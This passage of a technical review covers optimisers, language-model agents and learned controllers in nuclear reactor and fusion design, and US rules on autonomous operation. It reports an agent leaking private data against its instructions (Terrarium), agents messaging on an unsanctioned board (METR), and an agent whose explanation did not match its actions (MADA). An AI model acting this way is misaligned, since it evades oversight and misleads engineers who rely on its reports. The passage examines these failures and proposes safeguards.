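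According to the physics code, three of the six designs missed the required shutdown margin, and only one satisfied every constraint. Another exceeded only the upper limit on fuel life, which was set to avoid paying for unnecessary fuel. This can happen even if the surrogates are inaccurate only in places, because an optimiser that tries thousands of designs and keeps the extremes is likely to find the places where the predictions are too favourable.

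Seurin and Price acknowledge the discrepancies and say they wanted insight into trade-offs, not a finished design. They also think the limit on shutdown margin may be too strict, since about −1,200 pcm is enough for large water-cooled reactors. A looser limit may be justified, but it would not have made the surrogate more accurate.

An error that affects all designs equally can also matter when a design must meet a fixed limit. In *Techno-economic optimization of a heat-pipe microreactor, part I*, Seurin, Price and Nunez (2025) calculated power as an average over short sections of fuel, which understates the peak power along the fuel's length. They argue that the effect is about the same for every candidate and so does not affect their demonstration. This is a good argument when designs are only compared with one another, but a design that appears to be just inside a fixed limit may be outside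 it.

### Reinforcement learning as a rival

The optimiser in the microreactor studies uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. Seurin and Shirvan had developed the approach for refuelling pressurised water reactors. A neural network proposes a complete loading pattern, a physics code evaluates it, and the PPO algorithm adjusts the network to make choices that led to good patterns more likely. PPO learns its own way of searching, whereas MABS selects from search methods written by people.

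In the single-objective version, the score is the cost of electricity with a minus sign, less a penalty for each limit that the pattern breaks:

$$\text{penalty} = 25{,}000 \left(\frac{x - c}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $x$ is the calculated value and $c$ the limit. If the limit on a power peak is 1.45 and a pattern reaches 1.50, the penalty is about 30, far more than a typical electricity cost of 5.6 dollars per megawatt-hour. But if a pattern exceeds the limit by only 0.1 per cent, the penalty is 0.025, which slightly cheaper electricity could offset. Seurin and Shirvan therefore add a bonus of 1 for patterns that satisfy every limit.

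Seurin and Shirvan compared PPO with four older kinds of search on five refuelling problems, with ten runs of 20,000 patterns each. PPO had the best average on four problems, and an evolutionary method had the best on the fifth. They call PPO's lead statistically significant on two problems. On one of these, however, their own test of the best patterns showed no significant difference between PPO and the evolutionary method, so PPO has a significant lead over all four other methods on only one problem.

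In a longer comparison on one of the problems, with 50,000 patterns, only PPO found a pattern that satisfied every constraint, including a cycle of exactly 500 days. Three of the other four methods came within 1 per cent of every limit, so PPO's advantage was smaller than a count of successes suggests.

PEARL, Seurin and Shirvan's version for several objectives, rewards the network for patterns that would rank well on the Pareto front. They report that it outperformed NSGA-II, NSGA-III and other older methods on several measures, including hypervolume. They later noted that this comparison used only one run of each method on the refuelling problems.

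No published study compares PPO or PEARL with MABS on the same problem. Reinforcement learning needs many trials before the network becomes useful. The test reactor's simulations take 20 minutes each, so 20,000 trials would take 23 days with 12 running at once, while MABS used 1,000 trials. With the microreactor's simulations, 100,000 trials would take at least 450 years on one computing node, so Seurin and Price had to rely on surrogates. PPO has better evidence than MABS where a fast and accurate code exists, as it does for ordinary water-cooled reactors. When each trial is slow, MABS can work directly with the physics code and avoid the surrogate's errors, but it tests only a tiny part of the possible designs.

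### Who chooses from the front

MABS stops when it has produced a front, and an engineer has to choose from it. Seurin and Shirvan also describe the front as a way to help the designer decide based on numbers. People shape the front beforehand by setting the objectives and limits. In MABS, they can also add expert knowledge by giving each search agent its own range of designs to explore, and can raise or lower an agent's trigger values so that it runs more or less often.

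Nobody can study 200 layouts in equal depth, so software may also draw up the shortlist. Seurin and Price mention methods that would select any number of final designs for human review. Such a method has to weigh the objectives against one another, so it makes part of the choice before the engineer sees any designs. It can also select bad designs, and a review based on the surrogates alone might not catch them, since most of the six microreactor designs would have looked acceptable in such a review. It is safer to run the physics code on the whole front first and shortlist only designs that still pass.

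Power companies have been slow to hand this work to software. According to Seurin and Shirvan, Duke Energy and Southern Nuclear sometimes use optimisers based on simulated annealing, an older search method, while Constellation Energy prefers to design its reloads by hand. The published accounts of Kobayashi's agents, MABS and the reinforcement-learning optimisers do not report that any reactor owner has loaded a core designed by one of them, so all count as prototypes.

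## Language-model agents in reactor and fusion design

MABS chooses among search methods that its programmers wrote, and it can change only the variables they gave it. A *large language model*, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives, can start from a goal in plain English. If engineers connect it to the right software, it can write the input file for a physics code, start the run, read the output and decide what to try next. According to the review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), language-model agents now prepare the inputs, run the codes and process the results for reactor and radiation-shielding simulations. Dalton (2026), in *Oklo And INL Team Up On Using AI To Accelerate Advanced Reactor*, reported that the reactor developer Oklo will work with the contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory on AI for reactor and fuel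 design.

A surrounding program sends the language model the goal, the record of the work so far and a list of *tools*, such as "run this simulation" or "search this catalogue". The model outputs text, which may include a request to use one of the tools with particular values. The program, not the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the number of steps reaches a limit.

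An agent can therefore deal with situations nobody programmed it to handle, such as an unfamiliar error message or a catalogue with a missing figure. It can also change the problem it was given. In MABS, the code checked designs against a minimum cycle of 365 days, which no search agent could alter. A language model reads this limit as one sentence among thousands, and may drop or change it when it writes the next input.

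### AutoDONE and a cooling loop

AutoDONE, a prototype from Idaho National Laboratory, selects equipment for the supporting systems of a nuclear plant from products already on sale. Sinha Roy (2026), in *Autonomous Design Optimization for Nuclear Energy (AutoDONE)*, describes an orchestrator, which divides up the work, and four types of agent:

- Search agents, one for each kind of component, look through catalogues, databases or the web and return a ranked list of products.
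- The optimisation agent tries every combination, discards those that fail a physical test and ranks the rest, for example by operating cost.
- Behaviour modelling agents turn each selected product into a model with a few states, such as running, degraded and failed.
- The simulation agent joins these models and simulates years of operation, including events that disable several components at once.

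The orchestrator passes requests between the agents. In Sinha Roy's description of such systems, it also keeps the shared record of the task. AutoDONE limits the language model's freedom by using ordinary formulas to calculate feasibility and cost, and by having engineers fix the possible states of each component. The model mainly searches for products and extracts numbers from their descriptions.

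Sinha Roy tested AutoDONE on a cooling loop with one pump, one valve and one heat exchanger. AutoDONE offered the three cheapest combinations, and the user had to pick one before it simulated 1,000 ten-year periods. All three had the same valve, heat exchanger and estimated operating cost ($43,512 a year) and differed only in the pump. None of the pumps was suitable. Two were the wrong type, and the third, which the user selected, has a minimum head (the height to which it can lift water) of more than 300 feet, while the loop needed about 150. The names of the valve and heat exchanger also included characters that do not appear in the real product codes.

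AutoDONE's physical tests reject a pump with too little head, but apparently not one with too much. The identical costs are also suspicious, because pumping power at a given flow rises with the head. A pump that cannot work below 300 feet should use about twice as much power as an equally efficient one matched to 150 feet. The program seems to have based the cost on the pumping the loop required rather than on what the selected pump would deliver. When Sinha Roy checked the results by hand, the reliability figures looked reasonable, but the costs were far too low. She suspects an error in the prompts and calculation logic rather than an invention by the model.

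The program had flagged all three options for low data quality, but the warning did not single out the pump. Sinha Roy expects a finished version to take a design from concept to final form in two weeks instead of three months. A fair test of that projection would have to include the time engineers spend finding faults like these.

### Fusion capsules at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California built its Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) for *inertial fusion*, in which lasers crush a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until it ignites. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino et al., 2025) describes a planning agent that divides the user's request among three others. A simulation agent edits the input for MARBL, Livermore's physics code. A job management agent runs the code on a supercomputer, and an inverse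 design agent analyses the results and proposes the next designs. Each agent can use only a limited set of tools. Shachar and colleagues found this more practical for a reliable system than letting the agents run any code they wrote.

The agents share their conversation, which people can read, and a surrogate model trained on about 3,000 simulations to imitate MARBL. Shachar and colleagues call the surrogate a form of memory. For any set of layer thicknesses, it plots the fuel's temperature and density, and the language model uses the plot to choose what to try next.

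In the main test, a user asked for 20 capsule designs with different thicknesses for five layers, and told MADA to show its plan and wait for confirmation before evaluating them. A design succeeded if its fuel became hot and dense enough to cross a theoretical threshold for ignition. One of the first 20 designs succeeded, and eight returned no values. Fifteen succeeded in the second round, and all 20 succeeded in the ninth and last round.

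The final score is less impressive than it looks. The last 20 designs were small variations on one good design, with gas layers between 550 and 575 micrometres thick out of a permitted range of 100 to 900. Their scores also came from the surrogate, and Shachar and colleagues report no check of the final design with MARBL. For the heat-pipe microreactor, a similar check had overturned most of the surrogate's assessments. Shachar and colleagues accept that a traditional optimiser would have succeeded here too, and value MADA more for its flexibility and explanations.

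The published tables also show that the first 20 designs do not follow the agent's stated method, Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each thickness into 20 equal intervals, takes one value from each and shuffles the values among the designs. Five of the intervals for the gas layer contain no value, and five contain two. In the first ten designs, all five thicknesses increase together from each design to the next, which random shuffling would almost never produce. The search still succeeded, but anyone who relied on the stated method would overestimate how much of the range the first batch covered.

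The agent named one design as the best overall, with a peak areal density (density multiplied by thickness) of 0.21 grams per square centimetre, but the same five thicknesses appear in the final round with a value of 0.18. A trained surrogate normally gives the same output for the same input, so the agent probably misread a plot at least once. All the final-round values lie between 0.17 and 0.20, so the ranking of those designs may reflect only reading errors.

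Buntz (2025), in *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design*, reported that Livermore had "deployed" MADA, but the published tests are demonstrations in simulation. Shachar and colleagues say that designs for real experiments would need calibration against measured data. MADA is therefore classed here as a prototype.

### An 1,800-run campaign

In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of MADA on instabilities that can ruin a fusion capsule. One component reads the conversation and chooses which agent acts next, and each agent shares a summary of its result with all the others. This arrangement closely resembles the control component and shared store of a blackboard system, although Menon and colleagues do not use that term.

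In a first test, MADA simulated 40 designs in about 40 minutes and improved the score by 10 per cent. Menon and colleagues write that a comparable study typically takes an expert days, but they did not time an expert doing one.

The largest test used 1,800 simulations of a heavy fluid mixing with a lighter one. After the first 200, the two best designs had different patterns of initial disturbance. MADA proposed refining both, and also swapping their patterns while keeping each design's other settings. One of these swaps produced the least mixing of all, 0.0179, after 60 runs, whereas a thousand runs refining the best initial design had reached 0.0202. Refining that design alone would have missed this result, but Menon and colleagues did not compare MADA with an optimiser that could vary all ten settings at once, which might have found the same combination.

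### How often a language model misses

*Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a program narrower than AutoDONE or MADA proposes a bad design, which neither of those systems' tests did. A small language model lays out a fuel assembly by choosing which of 264 positions hold ordinary fuel rods and which hold rods with a neutron absorber. A fixed routine then sends the layout to OpenMC, a physics code. The target was a multiplication factor of 1.05, at which each generation of neutrons is 5 per cent larger than the last.

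All 10,000 layouts in the training data had 16 absorber rods, and none came near the target. Lee and colleagues then trained the model further on OpenMC's results, using DPO and GRPO, and its layouts then averaged about 36 absorbers. Only 101 of 500 randomly chosen layouts from the model came within 500 pcm of the target.

| Source of the layouts | Share within 500 pcm of the target | Best score in 2,000 trials (lower is better) |
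|---|---|---|
| Random, 0 to 264 absorbers | 0.4% | 1.77 |
| Random, 20 to 40 absorbers | 5.2% | 1.65 |
| Language model, DPO | 13.2% | 1.65 |
| Language model, GRPO | 27.2% | 1.66 |

The model hit the target far more often than random placement. But when Lee and colleagues limited the random search to 20 to 40 absorbers, a range they had learned from the model's results, its best layout was as good as the model's after the same number of trials. A designer who needs only one good assembly therefore gains mainly from learning that range. The miss rate also slightly understates the model's errors, because a separate routine had already corrected the length of its layouts and the positions of the fixed guide channels.

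The ten winning layouts missed the target by about 40 pcm on average in the simulations used during the search, but by 102 pcm (DPO) and 139 pcm (GRPO) in longer, more precise ones. The difference comes from noise in the search simulations, which is also a risk for MABS. All ten layouts still stayed within 500 pcm of the target, and their overall scores improved to about 1.52 (DPO) and 1.55 (GRPO) because power peaks were lower in the longer simulations.

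### The blackboard as shared memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and irrelevant text makes its answers worse. If agents send everything to one another, each soon has to read the whole conversation. Several groups have therefore returned to the blackboard. *ARIADNE* (2026), for example, presents a blackboard system for writing programs. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) gives two reasons why the design works, both familiar from the 1980s. Agents can use more of one another's information, and the system picks the next agent based on what is on the board, which avoids running agents that have nothing to add.

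Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, used a blackboard to answer questions from large collections of data files. Usually, a central agent assigns tasks to helper agents and has to know what each of them can do. In this system, the central agent posts a request on the blackboard, and the helpers, each of which has studied some of the files, decide whether they can answer it. On three sets of problems, the success rate was 13 to 57 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative. The tests concerned finding and analysing data, so they do not show that a blackboard would help as much in designing equipment.

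This is not a full blackboard system by Corkill's test, because no control component chooses among the helpers. The helpers write to a separate board that only the central agent reads, so they cannot see one another's answers. This stops one helper's mistake from influencing the rest, but it also removes a main benefit of the classic design, in which one specialist's contribution could trigger another's.

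*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of blackboards built to study leaks and false entries. Ten agents with private preferences used the boards to schedule meetings. In one test, an attacker asked an agent for private information that another agent had given it. The agent revealed the information even though its instructions forbade this, and a language model judging the results rated the leaked details 100 per cent accurate.

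False messages did less damage, lowering the agents' score from 81.8 to 80.8 after one round and to 79.1 after three. Nakamura and colleagues do not consider these differences significant. A single hostile agent lowered the score by only 0.1 in their measurement, although they write that one is enough to misalign the whole system.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and stronger models might keep secrets better. The false messages had only a small effect on scheduling meetings, where a slightly worse time lowers the score slightly. That may not hold in engineering, because a false heat limit can make an unacceptable reactor core look acceptable.

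### Inputs that run but are wrong

A physics code usually stops if its input file contains a syntax error, but it runs normally if a plausible number is wrong. For example, a document might give the flow in a 10-megawatt cooling loop as 1,900 gallons a minute. If these are US gallons, the flow is 120 kilograms a second and the water warms by 20 degrees Celsius. If the agent assumes imperial gallons, it enters 144 kilograms a second, and the simulated temperature rise is less than 17 degrees, which makes the loop look safer than it is.

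MADA's tools check the values they receive and return an error message if one is invalid, so the agent can correct it and resubmit. These checks would miss the mistake here, because both flows are reasonable. A heat balance would miss it too, because the heat, flow and temperature in the simulation all agree. Someone has to compare the input with the original document. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an agent that makes this comparison easier. The agent writes inputs for a code that simulates heat and flow in reactors, but first it puts the data it has extracted into a structured form for an engineer to review. In one test, it also labelled the values it had assumed because the documents did not give them. But an agent that doesn't notice there are two kinds of gallon has no reason to label its choice.

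### Limits that change without notice

Lee and colleagues showed how much a design can depend on one term of its objective. Their score penalised uneven power and any distance from the target multiplication factor. When they deliberately removed the second penalty, four of five runs ended with no absorbers, even though the training layouts, which had 16 absorbers, were already more than 11,000 pcm too reactive. An agent that rewrites its own objective could drop such a term by accident, and its designs would still score well on the remaining terms. Shachar and colleagues consider the freedom to try different objectives one of MADA's strengths, and it probably is one for exploring early ideas.

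Engineers can keep the limits in a file that the agent can read but not change, and have an ordinary program test every final design against that file. This protects only the limits that someone has thought to write in a form a program can test. AutoDONE's fixed tests let through two pumps of the wrong type, presumably because none of them checked pump type.

### One error on a shared board

Suppose three agents each report a value from a document, and an agent that reads the document gets the value wrong one time in 20. If all three read it independently, they are all wrong about once in 8,000 cases. If one reads it and the others copy its entry from the blackboard, all three are wrong once in 20 cases, and their agreement adds no evidence.

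The remedy is to record the source of each entry, whether a document, a simulation or another agent. An engineer can then count the independent sources for a value and, if it turns out to be false, find everything that depends on it. A separate agent can also check entries against the originals, and Sinha Roy plans to add an independent verification agent to AutoDONE. But if the checker uses the same language model, it may misread the same passage in the same way, so once in 8,000 is the best case.

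The record also covers only what passes through the board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. Designers should therefore not assume that agents use only the channels provided.

### Runs that do not repeat

Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a different word early in a run can lead to a different design. The supplier may also replace the model between runs. If engineers save every input file, tool request and the model version, others can repeat the simulations behind the final design, even if they cannot repeat the search that led to it. This is usually enough for a safety analysis, which examines the design itself, but it does not show whether another run would have found a better design.

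Engineers can also run the whole search several times. Menon and colleagues did this with a surrogate that predicts how far a jet of copper shoots out after an impact. When MADA was used to minimise the jet, all five runs reached the best possible value in fewer than 40 evaluations. All five runs to maximise the jet settled on 277 and missed the true maximum. The agent's recorded reasoning included a guess that 277 might be close to the maximum.

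Menon and colleagues stopped after five runs because the results agreed. Five successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a method with a 60 per cent success rate would succeed five times in a row about 8 per cent of the time. The second test also shows that runs can agree because they contain the same mistake.

### What the engineer approves

In the capsule test, the only stated requirement that MADA wait for approval was a sentence in the user's prompt, and Nakamura and colleagues' agent did not follow an instruction of that kind. The surrounding program can enforce the pause more safely by withholding the tool for starting simulations until someone gives permission.

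Menon and colleagues added approval points after early trials without them wasted computing time on badly conceived runs. In the large campaign, a person approved each follow-on study, the largest of which contained 1,000 simulations. Approving so many at once makes sense because a bad simulation wastes only computer time. Choosing a final design needs closer review, and a short list of options may not contain enough information for that. The options Sinha Roy published for the cooling loop give product names and costs, but not each pump's head, which would have revealed the problem with the winning option.

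Menon and colleagues also report that MADA's explanations increased the experts' confidence. That confidence is useful only if the explanations match what the agent did. Before the first batch of capsules, the agent explained Latin hypercube sampling correctly but then listed 20 designs that did not follow it. Reviewers who read only the explanation would have missed the mismatch.

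## Reactors that run with fewer operators, 2003 to 2026

A running reactor needs constant attention, and the developers of very small reactors, called *microreactors*, hope to provide most of it without people on site. Agarwal (2025), in *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, puts their output at about 20 megawatts of electricity, compared with 1,000 for a large reactor. Customers would include remote communities, military bases and places with an unreliable grid, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. In August 2026 the US Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run microreactors at military sites, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

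Staff add much more to the cost of each unit of electricity at a small reactor than at a large one. Filling one control room post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and training. If each costs $200,000 a year, the post costs $1 million. That adds about 13 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time, and nearly $13 if the reactor is 10 megawatts. When Idaho National Laboratory asked people with a stake in advanced reactors to rank four benefits of automation, lower operating costs came first, ahead of safety.

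### Four layers and a separate protection system

An autonomous controller has four layers:

1. **Measurement.** Instruments report the neutron level, temperatures, flows and the positions of the control rods or drums.
2. **Diagnosis.** The controller compares the readings with one another and with a model of the plant, to find out whether equipment or an instrument has failed.
3. **Choice of action.** It selects a response, such as reducing power to 80 per cent.
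4. **Actuation.** Motors move the rods or drums, within fixed limits on their speed.

Each layer relies on the one before it, so if the diagnosis is based on a false reading, the controller may choose an action suited to a different condition from the one the reactor is in.

The *protection system*, which shuts the reactor down when a reading passes a set limit, is separate from these layers. It has only one task, so it can be simple enough to test thoroughly, whereas a controller has to balance many aims and needs complicated software. Engineers keep the two apart so that one fault cannot both cause a dangerous condition and prevent the shutdown. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements call for separation, or at least functional independence, between them. This has to include the sensors, because a faulty detector that feeds both systems will give both the same wrong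 reading.

Reactors have long used automatic control. Canada's CANDU power reactors, for example, use a regulating system made up of many simple controllers. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes this kind of automation from autonomy. An automated system, such as a protection system, follows rules that people set in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. By this definition, an expert system with hand-written rules would count as automation even if it operated the plant.

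Proposals for autonomous reactors with several agents go back at least to 2003. That year, Uhrig, who had surveyed the nuclear industry's expert systems in the 1980s, and Lefteri Tsoukalas published a study in *Progress in Nuclear Energy* proposing multi-agent "anticipatory" control for advanced reactors that would run semi-autonomously for long periods. An anticipatory controller acts on both the plant's present state and a prediction of what the plant will do next.

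### The Michigan controller

Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested learned controllers on a simulation of the Holos-Quad, a proposed gas-cooled reactor that would fit in a shipping container and produce 22 megawatts of heat. Eight rotating drums around the core control its power. Each has neutron-absorbing material on one side, so turning that side towards the core lowers the power. Separate rods in the centre provide emergency shutdown.

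The controller had to make the reactor *follow load*, which means changing its power to match demand. Once a second it received the measured power, the previous measurement, the next target and the drum angle, and set the speed at which the drums turned. The speed limit was half a degree a second, so a half-turn would take six minutes whatever the controller chose. Tunkle and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, with the reward

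$$r = 2 - |p - p^*|$$

where $p$ is the measured power and $p^*$ the target, both as percentages of full power. A controller that missed the target by half a percentage point received 1.5. Training used a single 200-second pattern, in which demand fell from 100 to 55 per cent and rose again to 80.

For comparison, they tuned a *PID controller*, the standard industrial method, on the same pattern. It sets the drum speed $u$ from the present error $e$, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change:

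$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

The best values were 0.078 for $K_p$, zero for $K_i$ and 0.3 for $K_d$. With a steady error of 2 percentage points, the drums turn at about 0.16 degrees a second. They keep turning until the error is gone, so the controller can remove a lasting error even though $K_i$ is zero.

Tunkle and colleagues also tested several ways of moving the drums separately. In one version, eight agents each controlled one drum, using copies of the same trained network. The table shows the average error as a percentage of full power. The first two tests lasted 200 seconds, and the third lasted about five and a half hours.

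| Controller | Sharp changes | Down to 30% power | Long test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.0064 |
| One network, same command to all drums | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| One network, separate commands | 0.13 | 0.21 | 2.22 |
| Same, with a penalty for uneven commands | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Eight agents | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

(The published table labels three of the low-power results simply "test", apparently by mistake.)

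The single network that moved all the drums together did best overall on the short tests without wasting movement. On the long test, its average error was 0.26 per cent, about 40 times that of the PID controller. Over several hours, the reactor builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and the network's training had not included this effect. The error was still only 57 kilowatts of heat, and Tunkle and colleagues considered anything below 1 per cent acceptable. The PID controller also had a larger peak error than the network. The eight agents were slightly worse than PID on the first test, better at low power and about 30 times worse on the long test.

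### Good scores from bad movements

The network with separate commands had the lowest error on both short tests, but it did so by turning some drums in while turning others out. On the first test its drums moved 228 degrees in total, compared with 92 under PID control. In a real core, such movements could make one side much hotter than the other. The simulation could not show this because it used *point kinetics*, a model that treats the whole core as a single point.

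Adding a penalty for uneven commands did not solve the problem. Tunkle and colleagues report that this version failed quickly on the long test, and dividing its total error by its average error suggests that it ran for only about 26 minutes. The simulated reactor's power presumably exceeded 110 per cent, since that was the only condition for ending a test early.

The eight agents avoided uneven movements because identical networks give identical commands when their drums are at the same angle. When one drum stuck, they compensated by moving the other seven together. But in a real core, the drums nearest the stuck one might need to move more than the rest, and a point model cannot test this. Any error in the network would also be present in all eight copies.

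The learned controllers performed better than the PID controller when the power readings contained random noise. Tunkle and colleagues raised the noise to a standard deviation of 5 per cent of full power and ran 50 trials at each level. The result may partly reflect the choice of baseline, because practical controllers usually filter noisy readings first and this PID controller had no filter. The PID controller also did not receive the drum angle, which matters because turning a drum by one degree has twice as much effect at 90 degrees as at 30. Engineers could adjust a conventional controller for the angle, but the study did not test one adjusted this way.

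Tunkle and colleagues did not test the controller with a constantly biased sensor, during accidents, or with drums that respond at slightly different times. The controller therefore counts as a study, because the only evidence for it comes from a simplified simulation. Idaho National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy funded the work, according to the University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025).

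### From simulation to a real reactor

Other researchers have used more detailed models or given the learned program a smaller role. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training on a detailed simulation of a microreactor resembling Westinghouse's eVinci. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*, the existing controller stays in place and a trained agent adds a correction during fast changes in power. Engineers can reduce the harm from a bad correction by limiting its size.

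*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) instead adjusts the weight of the penalties for breaking limits during training. A fixed penalty can be too small to prevent violations, or so large that the program learns to do nothing, as happened when Tunkle and colleagues raised their penalty for uneven commands. The paper then tests the trained agent in a more detailed simulation, with an additional restriction on its actions for stability. Such a restriction is still useful because even a penalty that adjusts itself only discourages violations and does not rule them out.

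Idaho National Laboratory's ACORN controller is closer to a test on a physical reactor. It predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the best one, an approach called *model predictive control*. The team used operating data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, to develop models and compare controllers. One version of ACORN predicts the reactor's behaviour with short equations fitted to data, and another uses a neural network.

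When the controllers could act every second, PID had less than a third of the equation-based version's mean squared error, but took 177 actions to the other's 18. When they could act only every ten seconds, the equation-based version had less than a third of PID's error. Fewer actions mean less wear on the machinery, so the better choice depends on how quickly the reactor has to respond.

The neural-network version had an error of 2.09 at an interval of five seconds, about 17,000 times that of the equation-based version, but its errors at the other three intervals were small. Agarwal says it performs comparably when combined with a simple optimiser, so the optimiser may have caused the large error. A reactor operator would still need to know the cause, since an average over all the settings could hide the error.

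All these results come from models. In September 2025, the first tests of ACORN on PUR-1's digital control system were still planned for the project's next phase, so ACORN counts as a prototype. No learned controller ran a physical reactor in the published results described here.

### US rules on operators

The NRC wrote its older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, for large water-cooled reactors. A company that wants a smaller crew than those rules require must request an exemption. Under Part 53, an alternative to them, the company can instead justify its own staffing plan by analysis, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society.

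How much operator training and licensing Part 53 requires depends on whether a plant relies on human action for safety. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" is a plant whose design meets the safety criteria without human action in the accidents it must withstand. Such a plant can use "generally licensed" operators, while other plants need operators with individual licences, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*.

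Part 53 keeps a role for operators. *Facility licensee requirements*, in eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, allows only licensed people to work the controls and requires the owner to follow its approved staffing plan. In an emergency, the owner may depart from the licence conditions to protect the public, but only if a licensed person approves. This also applies to self-reliant plants, so a person keeps the authority to deal with an emergency that the rules did not foresee.

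Unlike the older rules, Part 53 allows a plant in ordinary operation to change its power automatically in response to outside signals. One of three safeguards must be able to block an unsafe change: an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with stricter limits than usual. An owner could therefore rely on an automated control system alone. If the same system also makes the changes, one false reading could cause it to make a change that it should have blocked, so a separate protection system would be a better safeguard.

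The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, issued in May 2026, would go further for microreactors by permitting remote or autonomous operation and sites in populated areas. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine. The rule would also replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections. To qualify, a reactor could hold at most 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel, and an accident could expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation in the United States.

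In October 2026 Part 57 was still a proposal. The NRC was also revising Part 55, its rules for operators' licences. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) includes that revision in a wider package of changes. PolicyRisk's *NRC's Routine Nuclear Plant License Tweaks* lists the package as open for comment until 9 November 2026.

### Principles for artificial intelligence

None of these staffing rules sets a test that a learned controller must pass. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist who led the NRC's work on its strategic plan, said that a review had found the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough" for artificial intelligence. But the review found gaps in the guidance. For example, Nuclear Engineering International points out that the guidance on clean air and low radiation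 in control rooms assumes people will be there. At an autonomous plant, the guidance might need to focus on protecting equipment. Artificial intelligence might also need extra tests before the plant starts.

In September 2024 the US, Canadian and British regulators published a joint paper of guiding principles for the safe and secure use of artificial intelligence in nuclear applications. The NRC then held a public workshop on the gaps in September 2025, on the day of Agarwal's presentation. Idaho National Laboratory's preliminary survey, which he presented, asked how much people would need to do in different phases of operation:

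| Phase | Extensive human action | Moderate | Limited or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Changing power | 5% | 46% | 49% |
| Startup and shutdown | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Abnormal conditions | 34% | 37% | 29% |

The percentages are consistent with a survey of only about 38 people. At most about a third said they were comfortable with artificial intelligence in a plant's control system. Respondents ranked the regulatory path as the biggest obstacle to automation, followed by cybersecurity, and put the technical limits of software last. That last ranking looks optimistic because so little testing has been done on physical reactors, although respondents may have been thinking of conventional automation.

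The NRC held another workshop in September 2026 on its own use of artificial intelligence and its progress on the regulatory questions. Later documents may be harder to find by keyword because the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page says the new term covers the same technologies.

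### One drifting sensor at five levels of autonomy

The NRC's strategic plan describes five "notional" levels of autonomy and notes that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny. To see how the levels differ, suppose a reactor is meant to run at full power, but the neutron detector that feeds its controller begins to read low. Every hour the reading falls by another 0.5 per cent of the true value, and the controller keeps raising the power to hold the reading at 100 per cent. The true power is about 105 per cent after 10 hours and about 110 per cent after 18.

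| NRC level | Who detects the drift | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no artificial intelligence | Operator, by comparing instruments | Operator | Operator |
| 1: insight | Operator, perhaps after a program suggests earlier maintenance | Operator | Operator |
| 2: collaboration | Program, which recommends lower power | Operator | Operator |
| 3: operation | Program | Program, under supervision | Program, unless the operator intervenes |
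| 4: fully autonomous | Program | Program | Program |

Level 2 keeps a human in the loop, while level 3 usually has one on the loop. At every level, a protection system with its own working detectors would shut the reactor down when power reached the limit, perhaps 110 per cent. If the protection system shared the faulty detector, it would receive a reading of 100 per cent throughout and would not shut the reactor down.

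Detecting sensor drift is the hardest step. When two detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third detector allows a majority vote, but the vote can fail if two detectors of the same make drift together. Coolant temperature and flow can help because they provide a separate measure of the reactor's heat. The Michigan controller received only power readings and the drum angle. The angle would slowly change as the sensor drifted, but xenon can have a similar effect, so the controller would have had little basis for distinguishing drift from xenon.

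There are hours to decide how to respond to this fault, so requiring a person's approval has few drawbacks if someone is available. At level 2, an operator could ask for a second measurement before changing the power, but could also accept a wrong recommendation through automation bias, as happened with control room advisers. If a sensor fails suddenly, there may be too little time for approval, and fixed limits and the protection system then matter more than the operator or the learned program.

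### Whether operators should have a safety function

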